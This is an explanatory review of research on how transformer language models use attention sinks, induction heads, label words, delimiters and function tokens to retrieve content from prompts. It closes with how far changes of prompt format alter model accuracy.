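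Sun and Marasović trained BERT on five language tasks and compared ordinary attention with effective attention. When most tokens attend to the same few positions, a plot of the weights shows vertical stripes, which in BERT usually mark the separators or the opening token. On a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another, 27.9 per cent of the ordinary attention plots had these stripes, compared with 11.5 per cent of the effective ones. On a task that tests the sentiment of film reviews, the share fell only from 17.6 to 14.6 per cent.

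They also measured attention from the opening token to various kinds of token in the last layer. The separator lost its dominance on every task except sentiment. Punctuation generally lost weight too, while nouns, pronouns and verbs gained weight and the opening token kept its own. So in BERT, much of the attention to separators and punctuation has no effect on the head's output. Some of it does have an effect, though, and BERT's heads may work differently from those of a model that reads in one direction.

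### Why sinks arise

Softmax makes an attention head's weights add up to one, so a head that attends to the object of a verb has to distribute the same total attention whether or not the text contains an object. If a token has a small value vector, the head can give it nearly all the weight and add almost nothing to the current hidden state.

Xiao and colleagues described the heavy attention to initial tokens in 2023 and named it the attention sink (cited in Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2025). In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu and colleagues found sinks in models of various sizes, even when the input was random tokens. In Llama-3-8B, the first token has an unusually large hidden state but much shorter key and value vectors than the average token. Its key still produces high attention scores because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries of other tokens.

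To test the role of softmax, Gu and colleagues trained models with sigmoid attention, in which each weight depends only on its own score and the weights don't have to add up to one. No sinks appeared in models of up to one billion parameters, so they conclude that softmax is at least part of the cause. Training also affects sinks, which appear only after a model has learned effectively from enough data and can move away from the first token under a different training objective.

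Another explanation is that sinks limit how much tokens mix (*Why do LLMs Attend to First Token?*). Without this limit, the hidden states could become too similar to tell apart after many layers. In tests on Gemma 7B, the first token slowed the spread of a small change through the network. Ruscio (2025), in *What Are You Sinking?*, argues that sinks provide stable reference points for the model's internal coordinates. These accounts can all be true, because a head that adds almost nothing also mixes very little.

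Removing a sink can disrupt a model even if the sink adds almost nothing to the head's output. Suppose the first token has a weight of 0.9 and a value near zero, and three other tokens have weights of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. If software deletes the first token's key and value to save memory, the other three weights rise to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 so that they still add up to one. The head then adds a vector about ten times as long to the hidden state, and later layers were not trained on such vectors.

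Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, cite Xiao and colleagues among those who hold that models need their sinks, although other researchers have proposed dispersing or removing them. Both views could be right if removing sinks harms a model that has learned to rely on them, but a model trained with a different kind of attention does not need them. Either way, a drop in performance after removing a sink does not show that the sink held information about the text.

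### Catch, tag, release

Sinks also appear at later tokens, including punctuation marks, and the positions of these sinks depend on the prompt. The first token is always available to absorb attention that a head has no other use for, so it is unclear why a model would develop more sinks. Wong, Zhang and colleagues describe a class of sinks that differ fundamentally from the first-token kind in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*.

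Zhang, Khan and Papyan propose that later sinks organise the text, in a process they call "catch, tag, release". A sink *catches* the attention of a group of tokens after it. The head copies the sink's value vector into each token, which *tags* the group by moving its hidden states in a shared direction. The tokens carry this tag into deeper layers (the *release*), where other heads can use it to find them. The researchers think the older explanations are right about the first token and that theirs applies to later sinks.

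They demonstrate the idea with a small task, which is to average the numbers after a separator and ignore those before it. For the sequence 5, 1, separator, 2, 4, the answer is 3. Each token starts as a pair of numbers, with its numerical value in the first entry and room for a tag in the second.

| Token | At the start | After the first layer | Weight in the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (5, −1) | (5, 0) | 0 |
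| 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| separator | (0, −100) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (2, 99) | 0.5 |
| 4 | (4, −1) | (4, 99) | 0.5 |

In the first layer, the score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. The score between the token 4 and the separator is 4 × 0 + (−1) × (−100) = 100, while the score between 4 and 5 is only 21, so the token 4 gives the separator practically all its attention. The separator's value vector is (0, 100), and adding it to (4, −1) gives (4, 99). The same happens to the token 2. The one-way rule prevents the numbers before the separator from attending to it, so they receive no tag.

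In the simplest version of the second layer, the score is the product of the two tokens' second entries. The last token therefore scores 99 × 99 = 9,801 with each tagged number and zero with everything else. The head splits its attention equally between 2 and 4, copies their first entries and outputs their average, 3. The separator is a strong sink that stores nothing about the numbers, but it is essential because it gives the second layer a retrieval cue for the right ones. Someone who measured only what the separator stores, or looked only at the second layer, where it receives no attention, would miss its function.

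Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer model with suitable parameters solves the task in this way when the separator's number grows without limit. The theorem shows that the mechanism is sufficient but does not rule out other solutions. In the abstract of their first version, however, they claim that tasks like averaging *necessitate* the mechanism. A revised version from September 2025, *Attention Sinks*, adds a minimal problem on which the mechanism emerges through training.

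The evidence from a real language model comes mostly from Phi-3 Medium. For one prompt, a head in layer 3 had two sinks that attracted attention from the tokens after them. The head's outputs fell into two groups, depending on which sink a token had attended to, and the hidden states at layer 17 showed a similar grouping. This shows that a tag could survive into deep layers, but not that later heads search for it. Tokens near the same sink also belong to the same stretch of text, which might make their hidden states similar even without a tag.

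A compression experiment comes closer to a causal test. Zhang and colleagues compared three methods that each remove half of the model's parameters. OATS keeps the low-rank part of the weight matrices, which the researchers associate with attention sinks, while Wanda and SparseGPT do not specifically protect it. In one head of the compressed model, setting the low-rank part to zero removed the sinks. In another head, the sink survived under OATS but not under the other two methods.

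The three compressed models did about equally well on MMLU when the prompt contained no solved examples. As the researchers added up to five examples, the OATS model pulled ahead, and the SparseGPT model did not improve. We would expect this if sinks helped the model keep the examples apart. But the compression methods change far more than sinks, and learning from examples may depend on other things that OATS happens to preserve. Removing the tags while leaving the rest of the network intact would be a stronger test.

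The revised version also reports that probes can extract meaningful information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true. If a tag comes from a punctuation mark's value vector, that mark must have held the information first, which would make it a summary token as well as a sink. But as with the decoders trained on full stops, the model may not use the information that a probe can extract.

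The length of a sink's value vector could help distinguish the two kinds. Attending to a token with a very short value vector lets a head do nothing, but it doesn't let the head tag other tokens. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a classifier that uses the amount of attention a model's sinks receive to detect false statements in the model's output. The classifier relies mostly on sinks with long value vectors, which suggests that some sinks carry information.

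### Adding attention and adding commas

If models relied on punctuation in proportion to the attention it receives, increasing that attention should help. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this on GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two Llama 3.2 models, the largest with 3.2 billion parameters. They grouped punctuation with articles and common prepositions as "function tokens" and added a fixed bonus to the attention score of each one, in all heads and layers. The largest bonus raised average attention to function tokens five positions back by 16 to 24 per cent.

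The extra attention brought no consistent benefit. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model did not improve significantly at any distance. OPT improved slightly at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse at 40 to 90, so the net effect was near zero. The larger Llama model got worse, but Dangal and Shakya ran that test with only two random samples and call the result preliminary.

This is weaker evidence against the use of punctuation than it may seem. The researchers checked whether attention had risen at a distance of five tokens but not at longer distances, so the null results at those distances might mean that the bonus had little effect there. The bonus was also the same for every function token, including every "the" and every comma, so it could not direct a head to the one full stop that mattered. If a few heads retrieve information at punctuation while most attend to it as a way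 of doing nothing, raising attention in all of them could help those few but disturb the rest.

Another experiment replaced function tokens with line breaks and measured how much the probability of a later word dropped, compared with replacing the same number of content words. In OPT, replacing prepositions caused a larger drop than replacing content words at 16 of 21 distances. Replacing punctuation did so at none of the distances in OPT or GPT-2 and at one of 21 in the smaller Llama model. But a line break is itself a structural marker, as Dangal and Shakya acknowledge. One that replaces a full stop may still show the model that the sentence has ended.

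Adding commas gave more positive results. The researchers inserted a comma wherever two content words stood next to each other, as a rough way of finding clause boundaries. For comparison, they inserted the same number of random content words at random positions. At a distance of 80 tokens in GPT-2, the probability of the target word fell by 0.007 with the commas and by 0.029 with the random words. The commas therefore did less damage than random words, which is not the same as improving on the original text. (The paper is inconsistent on this point, because its note on the results treats a negative change as favourable.)

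Compared with the original text, commas raised the target word by an average of 3,294 places in the larger Llama model's ranking of possible next tokens at a distance of 50, while random words raised it by 280. But the probabilities changed by only around 0.00001, so the model's most likely next token may well have stayed the same.

Inserting a random word at a random position is also a poor control for inserting a comma at a sensible one. Comparing different placements of function tokens avoids part of this problem. Placing the tokens by the clause-boundary rule worked better than inserting them every 10 or 20 tokens or filling long gaps between existing function tokens. Liu and colleagues found a similar advantage when they placed their markers at the ends of sentences. However, the clause-boundary rule is crude and would put a comma between "clever" and "poet", where no clause ends.

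Dangal and Shakya also tested whether average attention predicts retrieval. Each prompt contained four facts about people with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. OPT succeeded in 36 per cent of trials when the fact was 10 tokens back and in 84 per cent when it was 80 tokens back, although average attention was much lower at the longer distance. The spacing between the facts also changed, which may account for some of the improvement. The researchers put more weight on a comparison between models at 80 tokens, where OPT succeeded in 84.0 per cent of trials and the smaller Llama model in 58.5 per cent. OPT's attention had also fallen less with distance, so this result fits what attention would predict, although the researchers consider it the opposite.

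They conclude that function tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain, not because of the attention they receive. But a comma's hidden state can affect the output beyond the next token only if some later token attends to it. Their results are compatible with a model that retrieves information from commas and already attends to them enough to do so.

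## How attention heads find content by its markers

A retrieval cue is the feature an attention head uses to find a token. The cue can be the content itself, as when a question about Peru matches an earlier sentence about Peru, or it can come from a nearby marker, such as a label in front of the answer.

Markers can help an attention head find content, and they can also shape the query it searches with. In a few-shot prompt, every solved example has "Answer:" before its answer, and those labels can help a head find the answers. The prompt then ends with another "Answer:", whose colon is the current token, so the queries come from that colon's hidden state. Replacing every colon in the prompt with a dash changes both the markers between the examples and the query, so if the model gives a different answer, we can't tell which change mattered.

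### Induction heads

The induction head is an especially well understood retrieval mechanism. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens. If the current token has occurred before, the head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes that token more likely to come next. For example, if a text contains "A B" and later another "A", the head raises the probability of "B", whatever A and B are.

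When "A" appears again in a text, two heads in different layers work together to find the "B" that followed it earlier. The first, a previous-token head, copies information about each token into the token after it, so the hidden state of "B" includes the information that it follows "A". The induction head, in a later layer, matches the current "A" with this information, attends to "B", and copies "B" into the current hidden state.

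A prompt with repeated question-and-answer lines shows what a marker can and cannot do in this mechanism. The symbol ⏎ again stands for a line break:

```
Q: capital of Peru? A: Lima⏎Q: capital of Kenya? A: Nairobi⏎Q: capital of Peru? A:
```

The current token is the last colon, assuming that the tokeniser keeps letters and colons apart. Five earlier tokens come right after a colon, so a head that matches only the colon has five candidates. Longer matches leave fewer:

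| Token | Follows ":" | Follows "A:" | Follows "A:" and a question about Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital (line 1) | yes | no | no |
| Lima | yes | yes | yes |
| capital (line 2) | yes | no | no |
| Nairobi | yes | yes | no |
| capital (line 3) | yes | no | no |

Olsson and colleagues' definition lets a head match on recent tokens as well as the current one, so a head could match "A:" and narrow the search to the two answers. To choose Lima over Nairobi, the model also needs the content of the question. Earlier layers must have copied information about Peru into the representations of both the last colon and "Lima".

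The match also depends on using the same marker throughout the prompt. The same procedure would work if every "A:" were replaced with "A -". But if only the last line used the dash, a head that matched tokens literally would find no earlier dash, and so no answers.

Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads also match tokens that are merely similar, and that these heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context. In the 34 models they examined during training, induction heads formed in the same short period in which the models suddenly improved at using context. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced that ability, but Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence for large models as correlational. They also used a general measure of the ability, how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th, which does not test whether a model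 answers a few-shot prompt correctly. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the training time before an induction head appears in a simplified model grows with the square of the context length.

### A lookup with numbers

The following numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a change of layout could reach the answer. Suppose a prompt contains four solved examples, and a head compares the final colon with the four answers. The right one scores 3 and the others score 1 each. Under softmax the right answer's weight is

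$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + 3e^1} = \frac{20.1}{28.2} \approx 0.71$$

and each of the others gets about 0.10. Now remove the line breaks, so that each answer's hidden state also picks up some information from the neighbouring example. If this lowers the right answer's score from 3 to 2, its weight falls to 0.48, and each of the others rises to 0.17.

Whether the model's answer changes depends on the other three answers. If they are three different cities, the right city still gets almost three times as much weight as any of them. But suppose the examples are film reviews, with "positive" as the right answer and "negative" as each of the other three. The weights for "negative" add up, so after the change it gets 0.52 in total, while "positive" gets 0.48. If this head alone decided the answer, the model would change its classification, even though the same example still matches best.

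### Label words as anchors

Researchers have traced retrieval most closely in few-shot classification, where the prompt pairs example texts with label words such as "Positive" and the model has to supply the label for a new text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, proposed that the label words collect information about their examples in the early layers, and that the final token retrieves it from them in the later layers. They tested this on GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), using film reviews, news articles, dialogues and questions.

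"Label Words Are Anchors" (Wang et al., 2023) measured how information flows through a prompt that contains labelled examples. It multiplied each attention weight by how strongly a small change in that weight would affect the model's error. By this measure, the flow from the example text to the label words was large in early layers, and the flow from the label words to the final token dominated in later ones. Setting the attention from label words to all earlier tokens to zero in the first five layers changed the models' outputs substantially. Doing this in the last five layers, or to random other words, had little effect.

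Wang and colleagues tested what the layout contributes by compressing the examples in a prompt. They ran the examples through the model once, saved some of the hidden states at every layer, and gave the model only these in place of the examples. The label words' hidden states alone were not enough, because the model then gave a higher probability to common words like "the" than to any label. It also needed the hidden states of the layout, such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". With both, GPT-J scored 55.6 per cent on average, compared with 56.8 per cent for the full prompt, and gave the same label as with the full prompt in 89 per cent of cases.

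When the model was given only the plain text of the labels and layout, without the reviews, its accuracy was just 40.8 per cent, so the saved hidden states did contain information from the examples. It is less clear that only the label words hold this information. The researchers also combined the layout with random words from the examples, and the best of 20 random sets reached 52.3 per cent accuracy in GPT-J. That set matched the full prompt's label 71 per cent of the time, less often than the label words did, but its accuracy was within about three points of theirs.

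The label words' keys also helped predict the models' mistakes. On a task that sorts questions by type, Wang and colleagues measured how far apart the keys of different label words were in GPT2-XL. The keys for "Description" and "Entity" were the closest, and the model confused those two types most. If two keys are nearly the same, an attention head gives them nearly the same weight whatever the query is.

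### The colon before the label

In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho and colleagues (2024) report that a model first gathers the text of each example at the token just before its label, such as the colon in "sentiment:". In their account, the model then copies the result from that colon to the label word, and uses the colon at the end of the prompt to find the label words whose texts resemble the new one.

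To measure how well a token represents a text, researchers listed the 64 nearest neighbours of each of 512 texts, first by the token's hidden state and then by a separate model built to compare sentences. The more the two lists overlap, the better the token represents the text. In Llama 3 70B, the colon before the label scored highest of the tokens tested, and the label word scored poorly. A simple classifier could also predict the correct label from the colon's hidden state.

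To test whether the model uses this readable information, Cho and colleagues removed one type of attention link at a time from Llama 3 8B. For comparison, they removed the same number of links at random. The intact model scored 68.6 per cent with four examples in the prompt.

| Links removed in all layers | Points lost | Points lost with random links |
|---|---|---|
| From each example's text to the colon after it | 30.6 | 1.6 |
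| From the new text to the final colon | 28.4 | 0.6 |
| From each example's colon to its label word | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| From the label words to the final colon | 10.2 | 0.1 |

The model predicts the label at the final colon, so information from the new text has to reach that colon. Cutting the link between an example's colon and its label lowered performance by only 3.4 points. If label words got most of their information from the colon, the drop should have been much larger, so they may get it directly from the text instead. Cho and colleagues also found that tokens copy from the token before them throughout the prompt, and no more at label words than elsewhere. This part of the mechanism therefore looks like the ordinary previous-token copying that induction heads rely on, and not specific to the colon.

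The 30.6-point loss in the first row is also larger than the 17.9 points the model loses without any examples, so cutting those links must do more than hide the examples. Perhaps colons without text make the examples misleading. In the last row, the final colon can't attend to any label word, but the model still does better than with no examples. Some information from the examples must therefore reach the final colon by another path.

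### How one label word serves as key and value

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) distinguish what lets an attention head find a label word from what the head copies from it. Their prompts consist of lines such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar", where "foo" and "bar" stand for two classes of sentence. These labels are invented so that the model can't use what it already knows about the label words. An arrow comes before each label, as a colon does in other prompts, and the search starts at the last arrow.

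Gao and Gao compared pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, using three models of three to four billion parameters. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt reverses the right answer. In layers 21 to 29 of Qwen3-4B, copying only the value vectors at the label words from the swapped prompt into the original produced 86 per cent of the swap's effect, so these vectors carry the label's identity.

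Next they kept the labels and replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class, so that "foo" followed a complaint instead of a compliment. On prompts with six examples, the odds of the right label fell by a factor of about 18. This time the keys at the label words accounted for about four fifths of the effect on a logarithmic scale. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class hardly changed the answer. A label word may store more about its sentence than the class, but only the class affected the answer. In Llama-3.2-3B, switching to a sentence of the other class had a much weaker effect, changing the odds by a factor of about 1.3.

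About twenty heads in the middle layers attend from each label word to the words of its sentence and write the sentence's class into the label word. This fits the small loss that Cho and colleagues found when they cut the colon out of the path. At the final arrow, other heads compute the class of the new sentence. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare that class with the keys of the label words and copy the values of the label words that match.

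The models can't learn some rules from examples, such as one based on the third letter of a word, and get about half the answers right by chance. Gao and Gao supplied the missing key by writing the class into the label words' hidden states. Accuracy rose to 71 per cent, so the rest of the mechanism could evidently use the key once it was there.

The attention that such a head gives to all the matching labels follows from softmax. Leaving out the other tokens of the prompt, it is

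$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N - n) + e^{S}}$$

where $n$ of the $N$ labels match, each with score $L$, the others score zero, and $S$ is the score of the first token of the prompt, an attention sink. Suppose two of four labels match and $L$ is 1. If $S$ is also 1, the matching labels get 54 per cent of the attention. If $S$ is 4, they get 9 per cent. The matching labels still beat the non-matching ones by the same ratio, but the head copies very little from any of them.

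In Qwen3-4B, this score depends on whether labels repeat. When at least one label occurs twice, heads in the early layers detect the repetition, and the resulting signal at the final arrow lowers the sink's score by 1.8 to 3.7 in the three heads that the researchers examined most closely. The model gives the right label about 20 per cent of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80 per cent with two, and 96 per cent with six. A pattern across the whole prompt can therefore turn retrieval on or off, independently of how well any one label matches.

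With constants fitted to prompts of twelve examples, the formula described most heads well but predicted too much attention to matching labels in prompts of eighteen. Each head seems to divide a nearly fixed amount of attention among the matching labels. The study covers only two-way classification in small models. Its paired prompts changed sentences and labels but kept the arrow, so they do not test whether a different mark would work as well.

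### Hiding and replacing the template

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the marks in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*. They divided the examples in a prompt into three groups of tokens: template tokens (such as "Article:" and "Answer:"), stopwords (including punctuation), and content tokens (all other words). They let the model process the examples normally, then hid some of these tokens from the new question's attention while leaving the label words visible. The table gives average accuracy on six classification tasks, in per cent.

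| Model | No examples | Only content visible | Only stopwords visible | Only template visible | Everything visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 19.5 | 34.3 | 53.2 | 56.9 | 58.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 36.0 | 37.9 | 59.4 | 67.3 | 70.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.5 | 49.5 | 77.9 | 79.2 | 80.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.3 | 39.2 | 63.0 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Llama 33B | 54.6 | 47.9 | 72.3 | 79.2 | 81.6 |

Every model came within four points of its full score when it could attend only to the template and label words. Three of the five did worse than with no examples at all when they could attend only to the content words, even though these are far more numerous. So when answering, these models hardly need to attend to the words a human reader would consider the substance of the examples.

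Bai and colleagues also hid only the template, and accuracy fell by 23 to 34 points. Those figures are hard to interpret. OpenLlama's accuracies match its "only content" results to the first decimal on all six tasks, as if the visible stopwords had contributed nothing, yet the stopwords alone brought accuracy to 53 per cent. Either the content words distract the model badly or something went wrong in one of the two conditions. A newer model, Gemma 3 4B, still averaged 81 per cent on three tasks with the template hidden, only four to five points less than with the content or the stopwords hidden. It scored 80 per cent with only the stopwords visible and 18 per cent with only the content, so it apparently needed either the stopwords or the template, but not both.

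The content still matters indirectly. When the researchers deleted the content words from the prompt, no other token could take in information from them, and accuracy was 5.5 to 17.9 points lower than when the words were only hidden from the question. Bai and colleagues conclude that information moves from the content into the template and stopwords. But the label words were visible in both cases, and Wang and colleagues had found that label words collect information too, so the experiment shows that some visible token holds the information but not that the template does.

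Deleting the whole template except the line breaks and answers reduced accuracy to zero in every model. This also removed the marks from the new question, and when the researchers restored only the last mark of the prompt, accuracy returned to its original level. The drop therefore came from losing the final "Answer:", where the search starts, rather than from losing the marks in the examples. Without that final mark, the model had no sign that a label should come next.

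They then changed the template's labels in three ways, leaving the colons and line breaks in place. In the first version, they swapped the labels, so that "Answer:" came before the article and "Article:" before the answer. In the second, they replaced each label with a random string of letters and used the same strings in every example. In the third, they used different random strings in each example.

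| Model | Normal | Labels swapped | Same random strings | Different random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0 | 57.8 | 52.6 | 38.8 |
| Llama 7B | 74.8 | 49.8 | 15.5 | 11.6 |
| Llama 13B | 70.4 | 63.7 | 49.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama 33B | 81.6 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 64.2 |

Every model did better when the random strings repeated, which fits a mechanism that matches the end of the prompt with earlier occurrences of the same mark. The gap is 25 points for Llama 13B but only 4 for Llama 33B, which may rely on the repeated colons and line breaks instead. Meaning matters too, most of all in Llama 7B, which lost 59 points with random strings even when they repeated perfectly. Unlike a random string, "Answer:" indicates that a category should follow.

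Cho and colleagues ran a similar test on film reviews, with a template that put "sentence:" before each review and "sentiment:" before each label.

| Change to the template | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 91.6 |
| Line breaks removed | 93.4 |
| Colons removed | 85.7 |
| "sentence:" and "sentiment:" removed | 79.1 |
| All of these removed | 51.0 |
| Colon replaced by "@" | 91.4 |
| Colon replaced by "hello" | 78.9 |
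| Colon replaced by "positive" | 71.5 |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent. The model could do without any one type of marker, but it failed when all of them were removed, even though each review still came directly before its label. An "@" worked as well as a colon, so the marker doesn't need to be one that normally introduces an answer. Words with their own meaning worked less well as markers, and one of the possible answers worked worst. A head that looks for label words might well confuse a "positive" used as a separator with a "positive" used as a label.

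Without markers, Cho and colleagues' model fell to chance accuracy, while Bai and colleagues' models fell to zero. The scoring probably explains the difference. Cho and colleagues counted the most probable label as the answer, so a model that gave some other word a higher probability than any label would still get half of the reviews right.

### Dividing the prompt into examples

Before a model can match examples, it has to divide the prompt into separate examples. *A Mechanism for Sample-Efficient In-Context Learning for Sparse Retrieval Tasks* (Abernethy, Marinov and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal account of how attention could do this when the delimiters aren't specified in advance.

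In the prompt "red, white: flag; salt, pepper: table; pen, ink:", the comma, colon or semicolon could each separate an input from its label, or one example from the next. If the colon separates input from label and the semicolon separates examples, the first input is "red, white" and its label is "flag". If the comma separates input from label instead, the first label becomes "white: flag", which is unlikely text.

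The proposed mechanism tries every pair of candidate marks and keeps the pair that makes the resulting pieces most probable as ordinary text. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the inputs and labels that a pair produces, and $x_*$ is the input still waiting for a label, it maximises

$$p_0(x_*)\prod_{i=1}^{k} p_0(x_i)\,p_0(y_i)$$

where $p_0$ is the probability of a piece of text according to what the model learned in training. Each piece counts as a complete text, except for $x_*$, the unfinished end of the prompt.

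Abernethy and colleagues prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out this procedure. They also give an upper bound on the number of examples needed to find the right pair with high probability. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate marks, so a larger choice of marks requires few extra examples. It is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between correct and incorrect divisions, so a delimiter that doubles this gap, as the theorem measures it, cuts the bound to a quarter. A mark that never occurs inside the examples is therefore a good choice, and the proof assumes that the delimiters have this property.

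The theorem shows that a network of this type can divide prompts in this way, but not that any trained model does. The construction also needs many attention heads, because the number per layer grows with the square of the number of candidate marks. Ten marks would take on the order of a hundred heads in every layer, while Llama 3 70B has 64 per layer.

Cho and colleagues suggest a method that needs less computation. In an early layer of Llama 3 70B, more than half of the heads attended mainly to colons and line breaks, from tokens throughout the prompt. By adding information from these marks to each token, the heads might record how many delimiters came before it. Tokens in the same example would then have similar hidden states, which later heads could use to keep their attention within that example. This resembles the tags that Zhang, Khan and Papyan attribute to attention sinks. The evidence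 so far is a picture of the attention for a single prompt, and heads can attend to a delimiter without copying anything useful from it.

### Finding an item in a list

Lists pose the same problem on a smaller scale. For example, a prompt might contain "1. Ann: tea 2. Ben: coffee 3. Cal: milk" followed by a question about what Ben drinks. None of these few-shot studies changed a bullet or number while keeping the items the same, so we can only infer the marker's effect from the attention formula.

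A head could find "coffee" by position. The model would first establish that Ben is in the second item, and the head would then look for the drink in that item. A number gives the position directly, and bullets would let the model count. But models can represent positions without numbers or bullets. McCoy and colleagues decoded lists from full stops and could still recover the order of the words, even though only commas separated them.

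The head could also find a word through another word associated with it. In "Ann tea Ben coffee Cal milk", the model has already processed "Ben" when it reaches "coffee", so the key of "coffee" can include "belongs with Ben" and match a query about Ben. But "Ben" is next to both "tea" and "coffee", so a head that copies from the nearest name has to use the one on the correct side. A marker between the pairs could help by separating them. If the question is "What is item 2?", the number is the associated word, and removing it from the list removes the cue.

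If the order is reversed, as in "coffee: Ben", the key of "coffee" can't include anything about Ben, because a token can't draw on later tokens. The token "Ben" could instead carry a pointer, meaning information that identifies the token "coffee" itself. The final token would copy the pointer from "Ben" and use it as a query to attend to "coffee". A number or bullet could help the model attach the pointer to the right drink, but would add little once the pointer exists.

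If the model relies on the printed numbers to search by position, renumbering a list as 3, 1, 2 should disturb that search but not a search by name. Replacing the numbers with bullets should disturb neither, as long as the model can count the items. The few-shot prompt results are only a loose guide, since removing the line breaks between film reviews did no harm as long as other marks remained.

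### The function token hypothesis

Zhang, Lin and Li (2025), in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, make a much broader claim. They define function tokens roughly as Dangal and Shakya do, with conjunctions included, and call all other tokens content tokens. They hypothesise that function tokens activate the features of the context that best predict the next token, and so govern what that token is. They also propose that, during training, learning to predict the content tokens that follow function tokens increases the number of features a model has and updates its parameters, which is how it stores knowledge.

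To test the claim about retrieval, the researchers drew a graph linking each token to the internal model features it activates. A small number of function tokens activated most of the features. The researchers also followed individual cases in which function tokens activated predictive features from the context.

The graph is correlational evidence. A token such as "the" occurs in vastly more contexts than "volcano", so we would expect it to activate more features over a large sample of text even if it had no special function. We would have to correct for this before inferring much about retrieval from the number of links. A link also shows only that a feature was active at a token, which does not establish that the next word depended on it. To test for that dependence, researchers would have to switch off the features at function tokens and compare the effect with switching off the same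 number at content tokens.

During training, most of the prediction error comes from content tokens that follow function tokens. This is partly because thousands of nouns can follow "the", while "York" is a good guess after "New". The researchers conclude that the error forces function tokens to select the most predictive features, but it would be concentrated in the same places in a model that treated "the" like any other token. The high error explains why training would improve predictions at those positions, but not how the model makes them.

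The hypothesis mainly concerns where a search starts. It describes what happens at a function token, such as the colon after "Answer", when the model predicts the next word. It doesn't require later tokens to retrieve information from that colon. The few-shot experiments support a weaker version of the hypothesis. The last mark of a prompt matters a great deal, since restoring it alone brought the performance of Bai and colleagues' models back up from zero. But an "@" worked almost as well as a colon, although it seldom has that function in ordinary text. A token's usefulness there seems to depend at least as much on its place in the prompt as on its grammatical class.

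## How much a change of format changes the answers

If models use layout marks to find content, changing the layout should sometimes change their answers, which researchers can test without looking inside the model. Published estimates of format sensitivity, the change in a model's output between formats with the same content, range from almost nothing to more than 80 percentage points. These estimates depend heavily on what the researchers varied and how they scored the answers.

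### What counts as a change of format

*perturber* (2026), a service that rewrites prompts to test models, includes edits that change only the layout. It can turn numbered lists into dashed ones, double some spaces, break lines at a fixed width, or strip out Markdown, the plain-text symbols for headings, bullets and bold type. A paraphrase also changes the wording, which has large effects of its own, so *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) treats sensitivity to layout and sensitivity to wording separately.

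The choice and order of solved examples in a few-shot prompt can also change a model's answers. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) lists both among the known influences on a model's output, so a test of format has to keep them fixed.

The same prompt can also produce different answers, because models often choose each token at random according to its probability. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, ran each prompt five times on four models and got more than one distinct answer in 42.3 per cent of cases. If a single answer changes after an edit to the layout, it may have changed by chance.

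### Spread and standard deviation

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured format sensitivity by the spread, which is the best minus the worst accuracy over a set of formats $p_1, \ldots, p_n$:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i \text{acc}(p_i) - \min_i \text{acc}(p_i)$$

Testing more formats can widen the spread between the best and worst results but cannot narrow it. If a model's accuracy across formats follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, the expected spread is about 4.5 points with two formats, 12 with ten and 20 with a hundred, even though the model is equally sensitive to format in each case. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 formats would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17 per cent of their tasks.

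The standard deviation doesn't grow in this way, so a spread is much easier to interpret when the standard deviation is reported with it. For LLaMA-2-7B, the median standard deviation over 30 tasks was about 4 points, with 500 formats per task and 250 questions per format. Some of that variation may be due to chance. If every format gave the model the same 50 per cent chance of getting each question right, scores on 250 questions would still vary with a standard deviation of about 3 points.

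### Small changes to few-shot prompts

Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar to generate equivalent formats. Each format consists of fields such as "Passage:" and "Answer:", each followed by its text. The grammar can change a label's capitalization, the separator after it, the spacing between fields, and the way a list numbers its items, for example (A), [I] or 1. It never replaces a label with a synonym. If the list labels change, any mention of them in the instructions changes too. The solved examples and their order stayed the same throughout.

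"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" (Sclar et al., 2023) tested ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with one or five solved examples. The median gap in accuracy between a task's best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. On a fifth of the tasks, the gap was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. The largest gap was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect.

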